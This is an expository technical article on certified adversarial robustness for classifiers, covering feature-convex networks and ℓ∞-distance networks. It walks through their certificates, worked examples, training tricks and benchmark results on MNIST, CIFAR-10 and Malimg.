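Convexity makes it easy to bound a score from below but not from above. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, argue that a defender often needs only one of these bounds. Spammers want their email to pass as legitimate and have no reason to make legitimate email look like spam. Malware authors, fraudsters and operators of fake accounts are in the same position.

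Pfrommer and colleagues' classifier computes a score $g(x)$ and predicts the sensitive class, such as spam, when the score is positive. It aims to certify inputs in the sensitive class while keeping accuracy high on the other class. Adding a positive constant τ to the score enlarges every certified radius in the sensitive class but also causes more errors on the other class. A large enough τ would certify everything by classifying every email as spam. They therefore compare methods at the threshold where both classes have the same accuracy.

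### The tangent certificate

A convex function never falls below its tangent planes. For any perturbation δ,

$$g(x + \delta) \;\ge\; g(x) + \nabla g(x) \cdot \delta \;\ge\; g(x) - \varepsilon\,\|\nabla g(x)\|_1 .$$

The second step is Hölder's inequality, with no coordinate of δ larger than ε. The score stays positive as long as ε is below

$$r = \frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_1}.$$

This is the formula for the exact radius of a linear classifier, applied to the tangent plane. Because the score is convex, the gradient at the centre is enough, whereas a general nonlinear score would require the largest gradient norm in the ball. A certificate therefore takes one forward and one backward pass.

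For the function $g(x) = x^2 - 1$, the tangent underestimates the distance to the nearest zero. At $x = 3$ the score is 8 and the slope is 6, so the certified radius is 8/6 = 4/3. The tangent reaches zero at $x = 5/3$, but the curve flattens as $x$ decreases and does not reach zero until $x = 1$, at a distance of 2.

At a kink, where $g$ has no gradient, any vector that satisfies the tangent inequality can replace the gradient. These vectors are called subgradients, and some certify a larger radius than others. For example, let $g(x) = |x_1| + |x_2| - 1$ and consider the point (2, 0), where the score is 1. The subgradient (1, 0) has an ℓ1 norm of 1 and certifies a radius of 1. This is exact, because the nearest zero, (1, 0), is at ℓ∞ distance 1. The subgradient (1, 1) is also valid but certifies a radius of only 0.5.

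Nor does the problem go away when the input moves off the kink. At (2, 0.01) the only gradient is (1, 1), and the certified radius is 1.01/2 = 0.505, although the true distance is still 1. One remedy is to take the tangent at some other point $p$:

$$g(x + \delta) \;\ge\; g(p) + \nabla g(p) \cdot (x - p) - \varepsilon\,\|\nabla g(p)\|_1 .$$

With $p = (2, 0)$ and the subgradient (1, 0), this bound certifies the exact radius of 1 at (2, 0.01).

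### Lowering the score

An attack on the sensitive class has to minimise a convex function over a box. Every local minimum is a global one, so PGD with suitably shrinking steps converges to the worst attack. The formula above also gives a lower bound on the score at each point $p$ that the attack visits, so the attack can prove robustness. For $x^2 - 1$ at $x = 3$ with ε = 1.9, PGD ends at 1.1, where the score is 0.21. The tangent at 1.1 gives a lower bound of 0.21 over the whole ball, so the input is robust at ε = 1.9, whereas the tangent at $x = 3$ only certifies robustness up to 4/3.

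For an input-convex ReLU network, a linear program finds the exact minimum of the score. It replaces each equation $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with the two conditions $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge z$. These conditions allow $h$ to be overestimated, but every later weight is non-negative, so overestimating $h$ never lowers the score and the minimum is unchanged. In an ordinary network, an overestimated $h$ with a negative weight could lower the score without limit. The program needs one variable per input and hidden unit, and limits on pixel values can be added as linear constraints. The NP-completeness of verifying ReLU networks therefore does not apply to this direction of attack. The tangent formula gives a smaller radius than the linear program but is much faster.

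A badly behaved solver can still fail on a convex network, however. *Dual Certified White-Box Inference for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) compares methods for finding the minimum of such networks in other applications. Two versions of projected gradient descent solved all of the regular test problems, but on a set of stress tests, one solved every problem and the other solved none.

### Raising the score

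An attacker who wants to raise a convex score must maximize it over the box, and the maximum is attained at a corner. The box around a 784-pixel image has $2^{784}$ corners, and the gradient may lead to the wrong one. For example, let $g(x) = \max(x, -2x) - 1$, and start from $x = 0.1$ with $\varepsilon = 0.8$. The gradient points to the right, but the score at the right end of the interval, $x = 0.9$, is only $-0.1$. At the left end, $x = -0.7$, the score is $0.4$, which changes the prediction.

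With many inputs, finding the corner with the highest score is NP-hard. For example, the network that adds up $|x_i - x_j|$ over the edges of a graph is input-convex, because it has one hidden layer and positive output weights, and maximizing it over the cube from −1 to 1 solves MaxCut. This maximum equals the network's ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant, so computing that constant exactly is also NP-hard for input-convex networks, though the tangent certificate does not need it. *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) studies how hard the constant is to compute for networks with two layers.

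If the score depends on only a few pixels, it is feasible to check every corner of the perturbation box. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses this to build test cases for verifiers. Each rival score is a convex function of a small set of pixels, minus a constant large enough to keep the correct class ahead at every corner. The classifier is then robust by construction, but it can contain any number of unstable ReLUs, which a verifier that doesn't use convexity has to handle.

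Monotone networks avoid the search. *Optimal Control Via Neural Networks* (Chen, Shi and Zhang, 2018) requires all weights to be non-negative, including those of the first layer and the direct connections from the input, so the score never falls when an input value rises. The score's highest value in the ball is at the corner where every pixel increases by ε, and its lowest is where every pixel decreases by ε, with both corners clipped to the valid range. Two forward passes therefore give exact certificates for both classes. Interval bound propagation is also exact.

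Monotone scores are well suited to some one-sided problems. Spammers sometimes add innocent words to a message and leave the rest unchanged. If the features record which words are present and the spam score never falls when a word is added, this attack cannot succeed, however many words are added. Pfrommer and colleagues cite earlier malware detectors built on this principle, and note that they offer no protection against attackers who alter existing features.

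For images the restriction is severe, because a brighter pixel could never be evidence against a class. Chen and colleagues restore flexibility by feeding the network both $u$ and $-u$ for each input $u$. The network is still monotone in this doubled input, but an attacker who raises $u$ also lowers $-u$, so the attacker's best corner is again unknown. Bounding $u$ and $-u$ separately gives a valid bound, but it can be loose, as interval bounds are for $|u|$.

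### Adding absolute values

Another limitation of an input-convex classifier is that the inputs with $g(x) \le 0$ form a convex set, so every point on the line segment between two inputs assigned to the unprotected class is also assigned to that class. If one class clusters around the origin and the other surrounds it in a ring, the classifier can protect the ring but not the cluster, because any convex set that contains the ring also contains the cluster.

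Pfrommer and colleagues get around this with a fixed feature map in front of the convex network:

$$\varphi(x) = (x - \mu,\; |x - \mu|),$$

where μ is the mean of each colour channel over the dataset. A score such as $1 - |x_1| - |x_2|$ is linear in these features and positive only near the origin, so it can protect the cluster. They call the combination a feature-convex classifier. Theorem 3.1 gives its certified radius, which for ℓ∞ is

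$$r(x) = \frac{g(\varphi(x))}{\mathrm{Lip}_\infty(\varphi)\,\|\nabla g(\varphi(x))\|_1}.$$

The proof uses the tangent plane in feature space and the fact that a perturbation of size ε moves the features by at most $\mathrm{Lip}_\infty(\varphi)\,\varepsilon$. This map has Lipschitz constant 1, because neither $x_i - \mu$ nor its absolute value can change by more than $x_i$ does.

With the feature map, gradient attacks are no longer guaranteed to succeed. The score is convex in the features, but it need not be convex in the pixels, because the first layer may give $|x - \mu|$ a negative weight. For example, take one pixel with μ = 0 and, for simplicity, no limits on its value, and let the score be $1 + 0.5x - |x|$. At $x = 0.1$ the score is 0.95 and its slope is −0.5, so PGD increases $x$ to lower the score. With ε = 1, it stops at 1.1, where the score is still 0.45. Decreasing $x$ to −0.9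 would have lowered the score to −0.35.

The certificate remains valid where the attack fails. The gradient in feature space is (0.5, −1), so the certified radius is 0.95/1.5 ≈ 0.63. The true distance is about 0.77, to the zero at −2/3. The certified radius is smaller because the formula allows $x$ and $|x|$ to change independently. A sharper certificate would take little more computation. The tangent plane in feature space is a sum of terms that each depend on one pixel, so minimizing it exactly over the ball splits into one-pixel problems, as for boosted stumps. In this example, that calculation gives the true distance.

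On the CIFAR-10 task of telling cats from dogs, the feature map raised accuracy on unaltered test images from 60.2% to 72.6% when cats were the protected class, and from 66.4% to 72.4% when dogs were.

### Results in ℓ∞

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on four two-class tasks. They used handwritten 3s and 8s from MNIST, shirts and T-shirts from Fashion-MNIST, cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, and Malimg, a collection of malware files rendered as 512-by-512 greyscale images with one pixel per byte. The networks for MNIST and Malimg had two hidden layers, of 200 and 50 units, and no feature map. The other two tasks used convex convolutional networks with three and five convolutions. The design includes a final max pooling layer, but these experiments used a pooling window of a single pixel, so they did not test the effect of pooling.

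Penalizing the gradient's size during training enlarged the radii but lowered accuracy, which on cats and dogs fell from 72.6% without the penalty to 68.0% at the chosen strength. The penalty is based on the gradient's Euclidean norm, whereas the ℓ∞ radius depends on its ℓ1 norm, so the penalty is not ideal for this threat model.

The baselines included randomized smoothing with three kinds of noise, as well as "splitting", a deterministic variant of smoothing for ℓ1 perturbations. α,β-CROWN is a branch-and-bound verifier, and Cayley networks have convolutions with a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 1. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy on unaltered test images and the average time to certify one input.

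| Method | MNIST, 3 or 8 | Malimg | Fashion-MNIST, shirt or T-shirt | CIFAR-10, cat or dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-convex | 99.0%, 0.0016 s | 97.9%, 0.0030 s | 83.1%, 0.0018 s | 68.0%, 0.0018 s |
| Smoothing, Gaussian | 99.8%, 2.2 s | 98.0%, 112 s | 80.5%, 2.4 s | 65.0%, 5.8 s |
| Smoothing, Laplacian | 99.8%, 2.2 s | 98.0%, 115 s | 82.1%, 2.5 s | 66.6%, 5.8 s |
| Smoothing, uniform | 99.6%, 2.2 s | 98.4%, 112 s | 80.7%, 2.4 s | 67.2%, 5.8 s |
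| Splitting | 98.4%, 0.60 s | 98.6%, 994.5 s | 85.8%, 0.19 s | 73.0%, 0.77 s |
| α,β-CROWN | 99.2%, 6.1 s | 97.7%, 6.1 s | 83.9%, 6.4 s | 61.6%, 9.1 s |
| Cayley | 100%, 0.0005 s | – | 87.5%, 0.045 s | 76.1%, 0.044 s |
| ℓ∞-distance network | 100%, 0.14 s | – | 79.4%, 0.12 s | near 50%, – |

On MNIST, the ℓ∞-distance network, which has a small ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant by design, certified far larger ℓ∞ radii than any other method. It also certified the largest radii on Fashion-MNIST, though its accuracy was slightly lower. On cats and dogs it never did better than guessing, and on Malimg it and the Cayley network were too slow to run. The feature-convex network's radii were comparable to those of smoothing and α,β-CROWN on all four tasks. The ℓ1 certificates from splitting convert poorly to ℓ∞.

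The clearest gain is speed. Computing a certificate took at most three milliseconds and was over a thousand times faster than smoothing on every task. α,β-CROWN needed six to nine seconds to give a yes-or-no result for a single radius.

The comparable radii are less impressive than they seem. Gaussian smoothing is easy to match in ℓ∞ because its certificates are proved in Euclidean distance and shrink by a factor of 28 for MNIST and 512 for Malimg when converted. α,β-CROWN was tested on small networks with one hidden layer, trained adversarially with PGD, which are hard to certify. The comparison did not include a network trained with interval bounds, the obvious rival for ℓ∞. In a separate experiment on all pairs of MNIST digits, with shorter training, the median feature-convex radii were on the order of 0.1, and 3 against 8 was among the hardest pairs. By comparison, the interval-trained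 networks that Kaulen and colleagues retuned certify 94% of test images at radius 0.3 while classifying all ten digits.

Pfrommer and colleagues explain why the method does better in ℓ1, where it matched or beat every baseline, than in ℓ∞. The ℓ1 radius divides the score by the largest absolute entry of the gradient, which tends to shrink as an image gains pixels and the classifier relies less on each one. The ℓ∞ radius divides the score by the sum of the absolute entries, which grows with the number of pixels.

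### Convex separability

Pfrommer and colleagues found that restricting one class to a convex region does not prevent a classifier from separating the classes in the CIFAR-10 training set, though the restriction seems severe for natural images. They call an ordered pair of sets convexly separable if some closed convex set contains all of the second and none of the first. For finite sets, this means that no image in the first set is a weighted average of images in the second.

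They tried to reconstruct every training image of a cat as a weighted average of the 5,000 dog images, minimising the Euclidean error, and then did the reverse. Every attempt failed by a wide margin. No reconstruction had an ℓ1 error below 52, and a typical one had an ℓ1 error of 295, a Euclidean error of 6.65 and a largest pixel error of 0.38. Each class is therefore convexly separable from the other.

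Some input-convex network therefore classifies the whole training set perfectly. For each cat, there is a plane with that cat on the positive side and all the dogs on the other. The network has one ReLU unit for each plane and adds up their 5,000 outputs. The sum is convex, and it is zero for every dog and positive for every cat.

The reconstruction errors also imply that such a network could be robust on the training set. An ℓ1 error of at least 52 over 3,072 pixel values means that every cat is an ℓ∞ distance of at least 52/3,072 ≈ 0.017 from every mixture of dogs. Choosing each plane to separate the dogs from a ball around the cat would give a network with perfect training accuracy and a radius of about 4/255 at every cat.

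Trained networks fall far short of perfect training accuracy. Without the feature map or any random changes to the training images, the network reached a training accuracy of 73.4% with cats protected and 77.2% with dogs protected. Test accuracies were 57.3% and 63.9%, respectively. Pfrommer and colleagues posed reaching perfect training accuracy as an open problem and attributed the gap to design and optimisation. That is plausible for training accuracy, but the construction with one plane per cat only memorises the data, so it is not evidence that a convex classifier could do well on new images.

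They also proved a theorem about random data to explain why separability might be common in high dimension. For $M$ and $N$ points with independent uniform coordinates in $d$ dimensions, the probability that the first set is convexly separable from the second is at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{M!\,N!}{(M+N)!}\right)^{d},$$

and it is 1 when $d \ge M + N$. Neither part explains the CIFAR-10 result. With 5,000 images per class and 3,072 dimensions, the formula guarantees a probability below $10^{-3000}$. When $d \ge M + N$, even a linear classifier can fit the data.

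### One class, two labels

The most obvious objection is that half of the inputs get no certificate. Whether this matters depends on the application. For example, a business that wanted a spam filter to block a rival's legitimate email would attack in the unprotected direction. The defender can choose which class to protect by swapping the labels before training. On MNIST, the median radii for a pair of digits were usually similar whichever digit was protected, and the main exceptions were 1 against 9 and 4 against 8.

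A second objection is that most classifiers have more than two classes. Giving each class its own convex score does not work, because the difference between two convex scores is in general neither convex nor concave. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest two alternatives that still protect a single class. One makes the protected class's score convex and all the others concave, so that the protected score minus any other score is convex. The tangent certificate then gives a radius for each of the other classes, and the smallest of these is the certified radius.

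The other alternative puts a feature-convex classifier in front of an ordinary network. In a test on Malimg, the first stage separated "clean" files from malware, and a ResNet-18 then identified the malware family. The combined accuracy was 96.5%. The certificate proves that malware will not pass as clean, but not that the second stage will identify the right family. Because licences prevent the distribution of clean programs, the experiment used one of the malware families as the clean class, so it doesn't measure how well the system would recognise real harmless software.

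The ℓ∞ norm also suits malware poorly. Byte values are codes rather than intensities, so adding 1 to every byte of a program would usually destroy it while moving it only 1/255 in ℓ∞. An ℓ1 certificate of radius $r$ is easier to interpret, since it covers arbitrary changes to up to $r$ bytes. But Pfrommer and colleagues concede that reordering unrelated instructions can produce a very large change in any of these norms, and they expect little immediate practical effect.

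Some later work on certified malware detection uses methods that do not rely on convexity. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) classifies many versions of a file, each containing only part of its content, and takes a vote. An attacker who overwrites or inserts a limited number of bytes can influence only some of the votes, so a large enough majority proves deterministically that the attack cannot change the result. This threat model is closer than a norm ball to what malware authors do. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) takes a vote over randomly perturbed samples and derives a certified Euclidean radius that holds with high probability.

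## Networks built from ℓ∞ distances

The ℓ1 norm of the gradient, which limits the certificates of input-convex networks, never exceeds 1 in an ℓ∞-distance network, however many pixels or layers there are, and the certificate protects every class. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, replaced the weighted sum in each neuron with a distance:

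$$u(x) = \|x - w\|_\infty + b = \max_i |x_i - w_i| + b.$$

The weights $w$ act as a template. The neuron finds the coordinate in which the input differs most from the template and outputs that difference plus a bias. This function is nonlinear, so the network needs no ReLU. The class scores are the negatives of the last layer's outputs, so the network predicts the class with the smallest output.

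### Why depth does not weaken the certificate

If no coordinate of $x$ changes by more than ε, no difference $|x_i - w_i|$ changes by more than ε, and neither does the largest of them. For any two inputs,

$$|u(x') - u(x)| \le \|x' - x\|_\infty.$$

Every neuron in a layer satisfies this inequality, so no output of the layer changes by more than ε. The next layer's input therefore also changes by at most ε in ℓ∞ norm, and the same holds at every later layer. The whole network is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, so the half-margin certificate takes only one forward pass and doesn't require estimating the Lipschitz constant.

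The construction works only for ℓ∞. A single neuron that computes Euclidean distance is 1-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance, but a layer of such neurons is not. If $k$ neurons have the same weights, a perturbation of length η can change each output by η, which moves the vector of outputs by $\sqrt{k}\,\eta$. For a layer of 5,120 neurons, the factor $\sqrt{k}$ is about 72. With ℓ1 distances the factor is $k$, so AdderNet, a network that uses ℓ1 distances to avoid multiplications, has no comparable guarantee. The ℓ∞ norm of the change in the outputs is the largest change in any one output, so adding more neurons with the same change does not increase it.

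### A certificate for two neurons

As an example, a one-layer network has two inputs, two classes and no biases. Class A has the weights (0.2, 0.8), class B has (0.9, 0.3), and the input is (0.3, 0.6). The coordinate differences are 0.1 and 0.2 for A, and 0.6 and 0.3 for B. The ℓ∞ distances are 0.2 and 0.6, so the scores are −0.2 and −0.6. The margin is 0.4, and the certified radius is half of that, 0.2.

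This radius is exact because moving the input to (0.5, 0.4) changes each coordinate by 0.2 and makes both distances 0.4. The attacker can use the first coordinate to approach B and the second to move away from A, so both scores change at the full rate.

The certificate is loose when one coordinate determines both distances. Let the weights be (0.5, 0.5) for A and (0.9, 0.5) for B, and let the input be (0.2, 0.5). The distances are 0.3 and 0.7, so the certified radius is again 0.2. But moving the first coordinate towards B also moves it towards A, so the nearest tie, at (0.55, 0.85), is 0.35 away.

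### Convex neurons in a non-convex network

Each neuron is convex in its own input, because it is the largest of the linear functions $x_i - w_i + b$ and $w_i - x_i + b$. A stack of neurons need not be convex. For example, with one input, a first neuron with zero weight and bias computes $|x|$, and a second neuron with weight 1 and zero bias computes $\big||x| - 1\big|$. This function is not convex, because it equals 0 at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ but equals 1 at the midpoint, $x = 0$.

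A stack of these neurons need not be convex, because a distance falls as its input rises towards the weight. On a bounded range, a neuron can return the negative of one of its inputs. If all inputs lie between −1 and 1, a weight of 2 on the first input, zeros elsewhere and a bias of −2 give exactly $-x_1$. The stack stays convex if every weight after the first layer is at or below the lowest value that its input can take, since each later neuron then never falls when an input rises. This restriction resembles the non-negative weights of an input-convex network, but the training of ℓ∞-distance networks does not enforce it.

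Even with one layer, the margin is a difference between two distances, which is not convex in general. The worst attack can still be computed in that case. For an input with $d$ values, the distance to the correct class's weights is the largest of $2d$ linear functions. Replacing that distance with each function in turn and minimising the resulting margin over the ball gives $2d$ linear programs (1,568 for an MNIST image), and the lowest of their results is the exact minimum. This decomposition no longer works with more layers, but the half-margin certificate still applies.

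### What the networks can represent

Zhang, Cai and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that, on any bounded set of inputs, an ℓ∞-distance network can approximate any function that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ as closely as desired. The networks' small Lipschitz constant therefore does not restrict them to simple functions. The network needs a width of at most $d + 2$, but the theorem puts no limit on its depth.

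The usual proof for ReLU networks adds up many small bumps, and the sum could exceed the Lipschitz limit. The proof here takes a maximum instead. For a target function $t$ and a grid of points $z$, it uses

$$g(x) = \max_z \big[\, t(z) - \|x - z\|_\infty \,\big].$$

Each bracket is a pyramid whose peak touches $t$ at a grid point. Its sides fall at the steepest slope allowed to $t$, so it never rises above $t$. If every input lies within η of a grid point, $g$ is at most 2η below $t$. In each layer of the network, $d$ neurons copy the input, one computes the next pyramid, and one keeps the running maximum. An error of 0.1 requires ten grid values per pixel, so an MNIST-sized image needs $10^{784}$ pyramids.

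Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* that a far smaller network can reach 100% certified accuracy at ε = $r$ on any $r$-separated dataset, meaning one in which any two inputs with different labels are more than $2r$ apart in ℓ∞. For a dataset of $n$ inputs, a two-layer network with $n$ hidden neurons is enough.

The first layer stores every input as the weights of one neuron, so hidden neuron $i$ outputs the distance to $x_i$. The output neuron for class $j$ has a large weight $C$ for the stored inputs of that class, a weight of zero for the others and a bias of −$C$. It returns

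$$\max_{i:\,y_i = j} \big(C - \|x - x_i\|_\infty\big) - C = -\min_{i:\,y_i = j} \|x - x_i\|_\infty,$$

which serves directly as the score. At a stored input, the correct score is 0 and every other score is below −$2r$, so half the margin exceeds $r$. The values of $r$ that the paper quotes are 0.369 for MNIST and 0.106 for CIFAR-10, both above the usual ε. A version with $L$ layers needs about $n/(L-1) + K + 2d$ neurons per hidden layer for $K$ classes. For six layers and the CIFAR-10 training set, that is 16,154, roughly three times the width of the networks that the group trained.

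Zhang, Jiang and colleagues interpret a result by Mirman and colleagues as proving that interval bounds cannot certify any conventional network perfectly on a certain three-point dataset at ε = $r$. They contrast this with the theorem above and conclude that ℓ∞-distance networks have a fundamental advantage over conventional networks certified with intervals. The comparison is fair, but it concerns the largest radius that the data allow, and CIFAR-10's separation is more than three times 8/255. It also doesn't establish what a tighter verifier could prove about a conventional network.

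On new images, this construction is a nearest-neighbour rule, and the theorem does not apply. Zhang, Cai and colleagues do bound the robust error on new data by the share of training inputs with small margins plus a term of order $LW^2/(\delta\sqrt{n})$, where $L$ is the number of layers, $W$ is their width, $n$ is the number of training images and δ, at most 1, is the extra margin required in training. For six layers of width 5,120 and 50,000 images, this term is at least about 700,000 before constants and logarithms. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for networks of this size.

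### One gradient per neuron

Training is difficult because only the coordinate with the largest difference affects a neuron's output. The gradient is +1 or −1 for that coordinate and zero for all the others. A neuron with 5,120 inputs therefore adjusts only one weight for each training image. When Zhang, Cai and colleagues trained a network directly from random weights, less than 1% of the parameters changed in a whole pass over the data.

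Their main remedy is to train with the ℓp distance,

$$\|x - w\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |x_i - w_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

which approaches the ℓ∞ distance as $p$ grows. The size of the gradient for coordinate $i$ is $(|x_i - w_i|/\|x-w\|_p)^{p-1}$. At $p = 8$, a coordinate whose difference is 90% of the largest gets 48% as much gradient as the largest. At $p = 1000$ it gets essentially none. On CIFAR-10, training kept $p$ at 8 for 100 epochs, raised it exponentially to 1,000 over the next 650, and used the true ℓ∞ distance for the last 50.

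Three further changes adapt standard techniques to the new neuron:

- **Normalization.** Distances are never negative, so outputs drift upwards from layer to layer. With Gaussian weights, a zero input and 5,120 coordinates, the expected output is about 4.1. Batch normalisation would correct the drift, but it also rescales the outputs, which can raise the Lipschitz constant. The networks subtract the mean and omit the rescaling. After training, the mean becomes part of the bias.
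- **Initialisation.** Setting one weight of each neuron to −10 makes its output close to a copy of one input plus 10, and the normalization removes the 10. Extra layers then start out harmless. With ordinary random weights, training accuracy fell from 63.82% with seven layers to 58.72% with ten, but with the new initialisation it rose from 66.58% to 68.84%.
- **Weight decay.** The usual penalty shrinks all weights in proportion to their size, because it controls their Euclidean norm. The replacement penalises the ℓp norm for the current $p$, so it increasingly acts on the largest weight alone.

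The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as the changes accumulate. All versions use the normalization. The last column is for networks with a small conventional network (a head) on top.

| Training | Plain network | With a conventional head |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ distance from the start | 7.02% | 27.76% |
| ℓp distance with rising $p$ | 32.56% | 29.71% |
| … and the new initialisation | 32.71% | 35.02% |
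| … and ordinary weight decay | 29.01% | 32.49% |
| … and ℓp weight decay instead | 33.30% | 35.42% |

The ℓp distance accounts for nearly all the improvement in the plain network. Ordinary weight decay did more harm than using none.

### Why the hinge loss failed

A 1-Lipschitz network is certifiably robust at any input where its margin is large enough, so Zhang, Cai and colleagues trained the plain network with the hinge loss, $\max(\theta - m(x), 0)$. This loss is zero once the margin $m(x)$ reaches the threshold θ. A threshold just above 16/255 should be enough to certify ε = 8/255, but they used 80/255.

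Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that only 1.62% of the training images had reached the threshold. Even after 4,000 epochs, the share was below 2.5%. When nearly every image is below the threshold, the loss is just θ minus the average margin. Its gradient then doesn't depend on θ, and raising the margin of an already certified image lowers the loss as much as raising the margin of an image just short of certification. Smaller thresholds gave worse results, even on the training images.

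They traced the problem to the ℓp distance. A neuron that measures it has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of up to $d^{1/p}$ for $d$ inputs, because $\|\delta\|_p \le d^{1/p}\|\delta\|_\infty$. At $p = 8$ and a width of 5,120, the constant is about 2.9 per layer, and six layers give about 568. This is an upper bound, but the true rates are also large. They set $p$ back to 8 in a trained network, searched near test images with PGD, and found that the outputs changed on average at least 123.5 times as fast as the input.

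Early in training, a margin of 16/255 therefore guarantees a radius of about 0.014/255 instead of 8/255. A hinge loss with a low threshold stops enlarging these margins long before they are big enough. As $p$ rises, the margins shrink, and by then the gradients are too sparse to enlarge them again.

The repaired loss has two parts:

$$L = \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(s f(x), y\big) + \min\big\{\max\big(1 - m(x)/\theta,\, 0\big),\, 1\big\}.$$

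The cross-entropy loss $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ has no threshold, so it keeps enlarging the margins while $p$ is small. A conventional last layer can scale its scores to suit this loss, but an ℓ∞-distance layer cannot, so training also learns a scale $s$, which can be discarded afterwards. The second part, a clipped hinge loss, is constant for misclassified images, which are unlikely to become robust, so it focuses training on images with a positive margin. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the coefficient λ falls from 0.1 to 0.0005 as $p$ rises and is zero in the final epochs.

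| Loss, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 56.80% | 33.30% |
| Scaled cross-entropy | 55.58% | 33.23% |
| Cross-entropy with a margin threshold | 53.37% | 34.91% |
| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, fixed λ | 53.51% | 39.24% |
| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, falling λ | 54.30% | 40.06% |

Neither part works well alone. With λ at zero throughout training, accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing, because the clipped loss provides no gradient for a misclassified image. Letting λ fall adds less than a point to the best result with a fixed λ, but it makes the outcome much less sensitive to the choice of λ. The new networks trained for 1,300 epochs instead of 800, but 800 epochs already gave 39.61%. The architecture was unchanged, so the rise from 33.30% to 40.06% is almost entirely due to the loss.

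### Plain networks and conventional heads

Before the new loss, the best results came from networks with a conventional head. Zhang, Cai and colleagues replaced the last ℓ∞-distance layer with a hidden layer of 512 tanh units and a linear output layer. This head is not 1-Lipschitz, so the half-margin certificate does not cover the whole network. But a perturbation of size ε still changes each feature entering the head by at most ε, and interval bound propagation through the head's two layers can then bound the outputs. Training also uses these interval bounds.

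All the networks in the next table are fully connected, with 5,120 neurons per hidden ℓ∞-distance layer. The plain ones have five layers for MNIST and six for CIFAR-10. The figures are medians of eight runs. PGD took 20 steps in the first paper and 100 in the second.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Plain, hinge loss | 98.54% | 94.71% | 92.64% |
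| MNIST, 0.3 | With head | 98.56% | 95.28% | 93.09% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Plain, new loss | 98.56% | 94.73% | 93.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Plain, hinge loss | 56.80% | 37.46% | 33.30% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | With head | 50.80% | 37.06% | 35.42% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Plain, new loss | 54.30% | 41.84% | 40.06% |

On CIFAR-10, the head raised certified accuracy by about two points and cost six points of clean accuracy. The new loss made it unnecessary.

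On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the 40.06% is still more than four points above AD-CERT's 35.84%, the highest certified accuracy among the CNN7s of 2026. At 2/255, however, the plain network certifies 54.12%, against 65.08% for AD-CERT. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the retuned interval-trained networks are also ahead, at 94.00%. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a global Lipschitz limit helps most when ε is large. A conventional network can have steep slopes far from the data without losing its certificates, whereas an ℓ∞-distance network must satisfy the limit everywhere.

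The certificate also holds for convolutional layers. A convolutional neuron measures the ℓ∞ distance between its template and one window of the image, so the same proof shows that the layer is 1-Lipschitz. Mean or max pooling would preserve this property. Zhang, Cai and colleagues tested an eight-layer network with five convolutional ℓ∞-distance layers, one fully connected ℓ∞-distance layer and a conventional head. It had no pooling layers and used a stride of 2 once. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 34.30%, about one percentage point below that of the fully connected network with a head, and a forward pass took more than four times as many operations. The researchers called the experiment preliminary and reused the fully connected network's settings, so the result is weak evidence against convolution.

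Extra training data can raise certified accuracy. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) added images from a generative model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. With one million generated images and 1,600 epochs, the certified accuracy of an ℓ∞-distance network rose from 34.00% to 37.53%, and its clean accuracy rose from 57.19% to 62.02%. Ten million images gave slightly worse results than one million. Without extra data, their network's certified accuracy was well below the 40.06% achieved with the best training, so the gain might not carry over to that training.

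### Attacks on networks with sparse gradients

For the plain CIFAR-10 network with the new loss, true robust accuracy lies between the certified 40.06% and the 41.84% measured under PGD, ignoring differences between runs. About 14.2% of the test images are correctly classified but uncertified, and PGD found adversarial examples for seven-eighths of them. The half-margin certificate is therefore nearly exact for this network at this radius.

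PGD is poorly suited to these networks, which makes its success more striking. During backpropagation, each neuron passes the gradient to only one of its inputs, so the gradient of each score with respect to the image has a single non-zero entry. For a loss that combines ten scores, the gradient has at most ten non-zero entries across CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values. Not counting changes from a random start, PGD can alter at most 200 values in 20 steps and 1,000 in 100 steps.

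As with max pooling, lowering a neuron's output is harder than raising it. Suppose a neuron has zero weights and no bias, the input is (0.60, 0.59, 0.58), and ε = 0.1. A gradient-sign step lowers the first value to 0.50, but the output falls only to 0.59, because the second value is now the largest. The true minimum is 0.50, which requires lowering all three values. An attack that runs out of steps before it has reduced every large difference will make the network look more robust than it is.

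A conventional head combines thousands of features, so its gradient can be nonzero at many more pixels. On CIFAR-10, the gap between PGD and certified accuracy in the first paper was 4.2 points for the plain network and 1.6 with a head, which is consistent with PGD being weaker against the plain network. But the comparison is inconclusive, because the gaps on MNIST were almost equal, at 2.1 and 2.2 points, and the two networks' certificates also differ.

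One could attack a plain network by taking gradients from a copy that uses ℓp distances with a moderate $p$, then testing the altered image on the original. One could also use the Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Neither paper reports such an attack. Given the certificate, a stronger attack could not lower the 41.84% by as much as two points.

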